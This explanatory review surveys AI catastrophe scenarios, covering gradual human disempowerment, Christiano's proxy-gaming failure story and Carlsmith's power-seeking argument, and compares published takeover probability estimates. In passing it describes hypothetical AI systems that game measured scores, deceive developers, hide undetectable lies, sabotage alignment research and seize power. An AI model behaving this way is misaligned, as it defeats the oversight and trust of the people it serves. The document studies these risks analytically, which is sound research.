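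AI could remove this dependence in all three areas. In the economy, people would lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, ideas that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with those followers, but AI could keep producing and spreading such ideas. In government, officials would rely on AI to draft, interpret and apply laws, until the bureaucracy worked well without much human participation. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because each replacement saves time or money and organisations that refuse may lose to rivals, as in Critch's stories about automated companies.

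The three changes can reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to support campaigns and newspapers. If popular culture treats human oversight as old-fashioned, politicians have less reason to protect it. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to let them grow. Voters could instead tax AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could use one system to correct another, but argue that this becomes harder as people lose influence in all three systems.

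Finally, people may not be able to regain their influence, because they would need money, reliable information and organisation, and would have lost much of each. People also need land and energy that an AI-run economy could use for other things, so Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction or something similar.

This last step needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and points out that a low score describes only the present. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A city depends completely on its water company, for example, but it can still replace the directors. Bales makes a related point about sudden takeovers in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which is that showing AI systems will gain a great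 deal of power does not show that humans will lose theirs.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on workers' wages and spending. AI then takes over most production. Revenue rises to 300, but only 15 units, or 5%, now come from workers. The government also replaces most of its soldiers with drones and most of its officials with software.

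| What citizens can do | Effect before automation | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Stops most production and threatens 80% of revenue | Stops little production and threatens 5% of revenue |
| Refuse orders as soldiers or officials | The government cannot enforce its decisions | Machines enforce them |
| Leave the country | The state loses skills and taxes | The state saves money on services |
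| Vote | Soldiers and officials obey the winner | The result counts only if the machines obey the winner |

This country still has elections, and its citizens have kept all their rights. The first governments after automation may be generous, since they have three times as much money. But citizens now depend on their leaders' goodwill and on the law, because they can no longer withhold anything the state needs. If a later government wants citizens' land for data centres, the citizens have little to bargain with.

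*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a country whose government lives on AI profits to rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live mainly on income from oil or another resource. It argues that such a government would likewise lose its incentive to look after citizens, so governments should tax AI use before this happens. The tax would also make governments more dependent on AI, so it would help most if the law guaranteed citizens a share of the money.

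Rentier states support the argument only in part. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, which suggests that a population can lack power without being poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can survive oil income. Neither case is a full test, because oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers.

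### Systems that pursue what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a similar decline in the first part of his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He begins by noting that developers can use machine learning to train a system to raise a score, but that many of the things people care about are hard to score. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources.

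Suppose a police force uses an AI system that is scored on reducing reports of crime. At first it sends patrols to the right streets, and both crime and reports of crime fall. Once the easy improvements run out, the system finds that a longer complaint form also reduces reports. The police notice and add a survey of victims to the score, and the system then learns which neighbourhoods give reassuring answers. Each correction works for a while. As similar systems come to run companies, courts and ministries, people find it harder to tell whether life is improving or only the scores are. Christiano's story has no single moment at which the situation becomes irreversible.

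In Christiano's account, the fault lies in the AI systems, which are misaligned because they pursue the measure instead of what people wanted from it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the fault can lie in the institution, since a ministry's AI could do exactly what the ministry asks while the ministry serves people less and less. Christiano's scenario also fits the definition of a misaligned takeover, because AI systems with unwanted goals end up in lasting control, even though none of them rebels. A forecaster who gives takeover a high probability may therefore already be counting Christiano's scenario.

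### Collapse from accumulated harm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe results from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes it to collapse beyond recovery. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

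Her main example is a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

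An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one, already unstable markets collapse and riots follow. People who have learned to distrust everything they see also distrust instructions from the authorities. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate.

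Kasirzadeh presents the job losses and other numbers as details of a thought experiment, not as forecasts. A forecaster who sorts catastrophes by their last step would probably record this one as misuse or war, and so omit the years of accumulated damage.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the global disruption caused by COVID-19. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a society could never recover from one. Connections between countries can also help recovery, since undamaged regions can send food and equipment to damaged ones.

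She answers the objection that the process is too complex to predict by arguing that its complexity makes the account more realistic. She proposes monitoring for signs of instability and testing the hypothesis with computer simulations.

Accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment both develop slowly but can end differently. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the world breaks down, whereas the automated state in the earlier example could stay rich and peaceful while its citizens lost all influence.

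### Whether owners and leaders would lose power too

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts that human wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the data centres and companies. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, competition between cheaply copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson expects extreme inequality between humans but sees no reason for all humans to lose economic power.

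Kulveit replied that owners may struggle to keep their share of such a fast-changing economy, because they would have to know which new companies to invest in. Their property rights also depend on the state. Davidson answered that this is already true today. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that people who lose their savings can now live on their wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This argument is strong for ordinary people but weaker for the rich, who have more influence over what the state protects.

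The same reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally buy shares in the leading AI companies. Another participant observed that such barriers would hold AI systems back at least as much as humans. These barriers can explain why some people would fall behind others, but not why AI would overtake everyone.

Davidson thinks owners' spending as consumers would keep culture roughly in line with human interests. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what consumers want. He pointed to people with almost no money who influence some of the world's richest people through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. But this may not help much if the owners only want clicks, as many already do.

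Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where their policies were leading.

Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control such people have even now, because leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He uses the British monarch as an example. Medieval kings had a say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's tax authority collects money in the king's name without giving him any real say.

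A commenter objected that the way kings lost their power was closer to a violent takeover than a quiet decline. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, his son James II lost the throne in a revolution, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. The commenter granted that persuasion also played a part, since aristocrats read Voltaire and some were sincerely convinced. The example shows that a king can keep his title after losing his power, but it gives little support to the idea that rulers would not notice the loss.

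One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested how leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept an arrangement that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes full control. Rulers who care more about the distant future might have to accept similar terms, or lose to him long before the hundred years are up.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He calls his notes very rough and wrote them after a couple of days' thought. Even if he is right, the citizens of the automated state would still lose their influence. Permanent rule by a few hundred people could also count as an existential catastrophe, so his objection is partly about how to classify such a future.

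### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

People could seemingly protect their influence simply by asking an honest and capable AI assistant whether they are about to lose it and what to do. Kulveit replies that it matters whom the AI serves. If a government's systems serve the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions that no human really makes. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects citizens and the state to resist. Davidson asked why officials would not see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals.

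People also have to want the advice and act on it. One reader of the paper imagined officials early in a pandemic, working under rules that forbid testing for the disease. Half ask their AI assistants how to make testing legal, and the other half ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment. Every assistant does what its user wants, but testing may remain illegal. Good advice is therefore more useful to an investor protecting her own wealth, who can act alone, than to a country trying to negotiate a treaty, which needs others to cooperate.

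Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "aligned". Kulveit calls AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, but agrees that it could not if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson says that if AI were aligned even in Kulveit's weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he currently worries about AI that seeks power.

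Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the argument himself. In his scenario, about twenty companies lead in AI, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt the leaders' models for customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned. People prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop offering ones that are truthful about awkward subjects. To keep up with everyone else, people have to use systems that devote over 99% of their output to purposes of no value to humans. Some people see this happening, but others take their warnings as insults. Company and government leaders are too numerous and too hostile to one another to agree on a remedy.

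Davidson found this story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. One reason is that cultures often change radically because older generations die, which he does not expect to happen in this future. In his version, the final loss of control still requires misaligned AI. He also considered a version in which the alignment problem is solved and companies could build truthful AI but choose not to sell it. He found this less threatening, partly because the companies' own staff would want truthful AI for themselves.

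He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and refusing help from a wiser system might be a grave mistake. One can accept this and still worry about disempowerment, as long as people can take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise notes that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules.

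### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

Davidson thinks much of the work can wait because a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. While people were gradually losing control, millions of AI systems could spend years researching the problem, working more than a hundred times as fast as humans. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Or they might have no motive to help but not be hiding anything, in which case Davidson thinks people would probably notice. He accepts that slight misalignment might still persist.

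In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce movements that slow a technology down or redirect it. Such movements can start early because people act on what they expect, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks this could cause major social conflict before AI can replace most people.

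This is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries. She also asks how one might detect when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. And the conflicts Jedlička describes could end badly, since a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police sooner.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *h* be people's influence, on the scale from 0 to 1. Each year, 3% of it drifts away. People can win back some of what they have lost, but only if they notice the loss and still have the means to act, and both abilities shrink as *h* falls. The change in one year is then

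0.2*h*²(1 − *h*) − 0.03*h*

where 0.2 is an invented number for how strongly people respond. Starting from full influence, *h* settles at about 0.82, because correction balances drift at that level. But if a crisis pushes it below about 0.18, people can no longer correct fast enough, and their influence shrinks towards zero.

If more than 5% drifts away each year, *h* falls towards zero from any starting point. At 6%, *h* would fall by only 0.005 a year around the halfway mark, which people could easily mistake for stability.

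Jedlička essentially objects that gradual scenarios leave out the first term. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that this term becomes small when people need it most. Slow change is therefore reassuring only if people respond while they still have influence. For example, a general strike would be far more effective in the first years of automation than after companies had replaced most workers.

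### Looking for evidence

The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on reasoning and historical comparisons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a qualitative flowchart in which general-purpose AI displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy and eventually cannot afford basic necessities. Jedlička mentions a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself without limit. The model assumes no outside disruption except scarce resources, so it cannot test whether society would intervene.

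Research on how people use AI could test parts of the argument. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites a 2026 study of disempowerment patterns in real-world use of language models. Evidence that individuals defer to a chatbot would support the claim that people give up judgement voluntarily, but it would not show that their governments had stopped needing them or that they could not change their habits later.

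Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, to find the thresholds beyond which influence is in serious danger, and to measure which remedies work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI alone, the concept still needs a formal framework to define it. The paper suggests that once the concept is clearer, researchers could follow the same institutions over several years and look for a decline before the worst effects arrive.

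Choosing what to record would be difficult. The share of revenue that comes from wages is easy to track, but it measures how much a state depends on its workers, not whether they can still change its policy. Counting how often officials overrule an AI's recommendations is a more direct measure, although a low number may only mean that the recommendations are good. A ministry could learn more by reversing a few of the system's decisions to test whether the reversals take effect, and by running a department without AI for a week to see whether the staff can still do the work.

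## What published estimates say about takeover and other AI catastrophes

The structural critique of AI risk estimates assumes that these estimates put most of the risk on misaligned takeover. This is hard to check because most published figures either give one total for all AI catastrophes or cover takeover alone. Few people have divided the total among causes. In the clearest breakdowns, takeover makes up between about a fifth and a little over half of the total, and its share can depend heavily on how the forecaster classifies a slow loss of control.

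### The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios had occurred, with a sixth option for anything else.

Three of the scenarios resembled takeover. In "Superintelligence", a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two came from Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. Part 1 is the slow decline described earlier, in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. In part 2, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, humans die out or lose all control. The remaining scenarios were a war made catastrophic by AI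 and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The median total for the three takeover scenarios was 50%, more than the sum of their medians. This can happen when researchers disagree about which scenario is most likely. For example, if three researchers each give 60% to a different takeover scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for each scenario is 10%, but every researcher's total is 80%.

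Means can be added, so they are better for testing what happens if part 1 counts as a structural risk. The mean answers were 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for part 2, 18% for part 1, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for "other", which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Category | Part 1 counted as takeover | Part 1 counted as structural |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 50% | 32% |
| Part 1 | included above | 18% |
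| War and misuse | 26% | 26% |
| Other | 25% | 25% |

Part 1 can reasonably be classified either way. It fits the definition of misaligned takeover, but competition probably explains why people keep handing work to such systems despite warnings. If war made up half of the 26% and also counted as structural, the structural share would be about 31%, almost the same as takeover's. But some respondents who chose "other" described variations on the takeover scenarios, so takeover's real share may be higher than either column shows.

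Respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence", perhaps because they had come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first.

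Respondents to the same survey put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked 44 researchers about a narrower risk, from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Their median was 30% and their mean was 40%, both higher than the first survey's figures for the total risk.

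One reason is that the two surveys reached different people. Among respondents who named an employer, about 19% in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the earlier one. The MIRI staff's mean estimate was 80%, but researchers who named other employers still averaged 28%. Bensinger also noted that the 2020 survey offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Subtracting one survey's takeover figure from another's total is therefore a poor way to estimate the remaining risk, and with these two surveys it would give a negative number.

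### Christiano's and Ord's figures

In 2023, Christiano put the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems that humans built | 15% |
| Takeover by later systems that AI built | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Another permanent failure, such as a lasting dystopia | 15% |
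| Total | 46% |

Takeover makes up 22 of the 46 percentage points, or 48%, which is a surprisingly low share given that Christiano is an alignment researcher and defines takeover broadly. He counts any world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, even if nobody dies. His 15% for other permanent failures includes people driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments, which resembles some of Dafoe's pathways.

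Christiano warned that only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his daily work. He had thought about the other questions only in passing, and he did not recommend relying on any of his answers. He also said that his numbers changed daily, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. The 31 points outside his field could easily be too high or too low, which would change takeover's share of the total.

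In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives more weight to takeover. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He assigns 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks from human activity, 1 in 50 to other risks from human activity, and 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war.

The table divides all existential risk among its rows, so the AI row does not include every catastrophe AI might contribute to. If AI unsettled deterrence and a nuclear war followed, that war would belong in the nuclear row. A permanent dictatorship based on AI surveillance would belong with the other human risks. The table therefore cannot show exactly what share of AI risk comes from takeover. But even if AI contributed to every catastrophe in the other rows, unaligned AI would still account for more than half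 of the total, so takeover would remain the largest AI risk.

Ord also discussed war between the great powers as a risk factor. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk, a chance of about 1 in 60, would disappear if they were certain to stay at peace. The nuclear row is only 1 in 1,000, so most of the risk from great-power war must come from catastrophes that the table lists under other causes. The table does not show how much of it belongs to the AI row.

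### How totals become takeover figures

Summaries sometimes attribute more of the estimated risk to takeover than the forecasters themselves did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces part of a Wikipedia list of "p(doom)" estimates and describes p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. The list gives 50% for Christiano, although in 2023 he gave 22% for takeover and 11% for most humans dying as a result. It gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, with a note that this includes intentional misuse.

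The same list gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports it as 10–20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Some of the experts included causes other than takeover or did not say what they were counting, so treating all these numbers as takeover estimates would make it seem that experts give little weight to other causes.

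Other figures cover only takeover. Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate, for example, concerns AI systems that seek power. In a 2026 discussion, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the probability of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He called takeover the main reason he expects massive loss of life in that period, but gave no probabilities for other causes.

Estimates of takeover and extinction can also differ widely. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, thinks human extinction is about 25% likely if AI takes over, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% estimate for takeover, that gives about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. A survey question about extinction alone would leave out most of the takeover risk he estimates.

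### Surveys and panels from 2025 and 2026

Organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees in February 2026. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. That question did not cover causes. The organisers also asked where the field should direct its resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean response was +0.78 for the danger of people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for misaligned takeover.

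In a separate poll of only 16 people at the summit, the philosopher William MacAskill found that concentration of human power ranked as the top priority and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Respondents could rank them this way and still think AI takeover more likely. MacAskill himself thought AI safety received perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as concentration of power, so an extra researcher might achieve more by working on concentration of power. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays that treated people seizing power with AI as a priority, so the high score may partly reflect what attendees had just read. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the essays.

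Rankings by organisations also don't show how the probability of catastrophe is divided among different causes. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks power-seeking AI takeover as the top problem and places concentration of power among the most pressing.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives expert estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from 24 AI risks. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Experts made two estimates for each risk in their own area, first assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

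| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% for misalignment is the 9% estimated with precautions plus the reported 8-point fall. Misalignment ranks below three other risks here, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competition.

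The experts gave at least 10% to 18 of the 24 risks and more than 5% to the rest. These probabilities add up to more than 200%, so they are not shares of a total. "Dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm caused by misaligned systems, and competition can contribute to nearly every other risk on the list. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate how often the risks would occur together.

They also set a low threshold for catastrophe, counting any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A very expensive cyberattack would qualify just as a takeover would, and is probably much easier to imagine within five years. The ranking is therefore good evidence that these experts worry about many causes of large-scale harm, but weak evidence about existential catastrophe.

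Estimates are much lower when the threshold for catastrophe is higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. With slow progress, the median was 2% by 2100.

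The institute compared AI with other dangers but did not divide the AI risk among misalignment, misuse and competition. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some forecasters gave AI a high share because they expected it to be involved in almost every kind of catastrophe, so the risk they attributed to AI could include pandemics and wars as well as a takeover.

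The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The causes forecasters most often expected were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

The 2026 result that gives the most weight to takeover comes from a survey of language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same questions to 241 models. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%. On the most likely primary cause, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI, 10% were a competitive race, 1% were organisational failures and almost none were malicious use.

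The 88% is the share of answers that chose loss of control as the main cause, which could be much higher than the probability the models would give it. If every model gave loss of control a 60% chance of being the main cause and a race 40%, they would all choose loss of control, and its share of answers would be 100%. Kauk also thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. The result may therefore show that takeover dominates writing about AI risk, but it adds little evidence about what will happen. The 1,321 AI researchers who had earlier answered the same probability question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, but there is no comparable breakdown of their answers by cause.

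### People who give takeover a smaller share

Some people consider takeover much less likely than other AI catastrophes. A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He gave about 8% to people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so takeover makes up about a quarter of his total.

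He reached the 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five things go wrong. He gave 90% to someone building superintelligent agents, 30% to ordinary training failing to align them, 30% to better methods also failing, 40% to people not shutting the AI down after a near miss, and 80% to the AI being able to defeat humanity:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. If he doubled the probabilities for the two alignment steps to 60% each, takeover would rise to 10.4% and overtake the other causes. His low share for takeover thus comes largely from optimism about alignment, and someone less optimistic could put takeover first even if they shared his view of misuse and dictatorship.

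In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, another participant estimated a roughly 40% chance of a group of outcomes that included gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. The same participant put the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%, after allowing for measures to control it. If the two categories do not overlap, takeover accounts for a fifth of the total. Some of the 40% may not be existential, however, because democracies can recover.

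Davidson would divide the risk differently, since he considers gradual disempowerment by aligned AI much less likely than extreme concentration of power. He has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, compared with perhaps 2% for a coup without AI. Both he and the participant in the online debate take concentration of power seriously, but the participant grouped it with gradual disempowerment, so readers cannot tell from their figures how far they disagree about either one.

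*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* explains why these categories are hard to separate. A misaligned takeover or gradual disempowerment could leave most power with a few actors, or spread it among many actors, none of them human. The author had no firm view on how to divide the probability between these outcomes.

### Which estimates can be compared

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Takeover's share |
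|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Any time | 50%, or 32% without part 1 |
| Christiano | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 48% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next hundred years | More than half of all risk |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI | No fixed period | About 25% |
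| Participant in online debate | Takeover, disempowerment, concentrated power and loss of democracy | No fixed period | About 20% |
| 2026 summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | No breakdown |
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2025–2030 | Overlapping categories |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths of over 10% of people | Up to 2100 | No breakdown |
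| Kauk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, according to language models | No fixed period | 88% of answers |

The 2020 survey and Christiano's figures are the easiest to compare because both divide permanent catastrophes into categories that hardly overlap. In both, takeover accounts for about half of the risk. This agreement is less significant than it looks, because two of the survey's three takeover scenarios came from Christiano, and his broad definition of takeover would include the slow loss of control in part 1. Moving such losses of control into a structural category would also reduce his 22% estimate for takeover, though he did not say by how much.

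The shares from the reviewer and the online debate are only roughly comparable with these two. They show that some informed people put takeover below other causes, but two people who chose to publish their views can't show how common that view is. Ord's share has a different denominator, and of all the shares it best supports the critics' description of his estimate.

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether researchers now attribute less of the existential risk from AI to takeover than they did in 2020. Saeri and colleagues asked about much smaller harms, and neither the summit nor the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to divide existential risk among causes. Repeating the 2020 questions would show this more directly, especially if the same respondents were also asked how likely each scenario would be without a race between developers.

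## How much competitive pressure is already counted in takeover estimates

None of these surveys asked forecasters how likely a takeover would be if developers did not compete. A reader can get a rough answer from an estimate that divides takeover into steps, by changing the numbers for the steps where competition matters. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy.

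The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. His argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

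| Premise | Credence | Product so far | Role of competition between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Not discussed |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Small |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | One reason among several |
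| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | Large |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Large |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note gives no new credences for the premises. Even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to about 8%, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about some of the others.

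Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as rough. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also left out catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned systems seeking power, such as AI giving power to the wrong people. The report therefore can't be used to work out what share of all AI risk comes from takeover, though it does show what he thinks takeover depends on.

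### Where competition enters the argument

Carlsmith bases the second premise mainly on usefulness, though it sounds like a claim about rivalry. Many tasks that people want done seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. He illustrates what he means by an incentive with tables. If people want tables, and the only ones anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though everyone would prefer fire-resistant ones. A company with no rivals would have this incentive too.

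Competition matters more in the third premise, because it affects which systems look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many faults, and companies to fear lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A flawed system may still look attractive because it deceives its developers, because they overestimate how well they can control it, or because its abilities are very profitable. He adds that "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" may lead some developers to deploy a system even when they know it might be misaligned.

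The fourth premise depends on what developers decide to do with such systems. Carlsmith lists seven motives for deploying one, including profit, prestige and the thrill of scientific discovery. Only two are directly about rivals: the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to stop someone else from deploying first. But he thinks one developer's risk-taking can push rivals to take more risk, as in the race model, and that those who refuse may have to drop out. Even if nobody lowers their standards in response, the least careful developers may move fastest and end up with the most powerful systems.

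He separates this from a problem that would remain without a race. A developer that deploys a risky system keeps the profit, while other people bear most of the possible harm. Each deployment may also look fairly safe by itself, but if fifty deployments each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 39%. A treaty that ended the race but still let developers impose risks on outsiders would not solve this problem.

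Carlsmith shows how hard it could be to refuse a useful system by imagining that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for their users in exchange for food and entertainment, but they would take power if they saw a good opportunity. People who decline their help lose elections and fall behind their business and military rivals. Competition is part of the temptation, but a government facing a pandemic might use the chimpanzees even if no other country existed.

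In the fifth premise, people have already seen serious damage and must stop it from growing. Carlsmith gives three reasons why early warnings might not be enough. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, a developer that penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. Second, more capable systems may give fewer warnings because they are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings and put competitive pressure on careful ones to do the same.

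Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system the alignment tax. If the tax is high, careful developers and others who defend themselves with only aligned systems may be weaker than the misaligned systems they are trying to stop.

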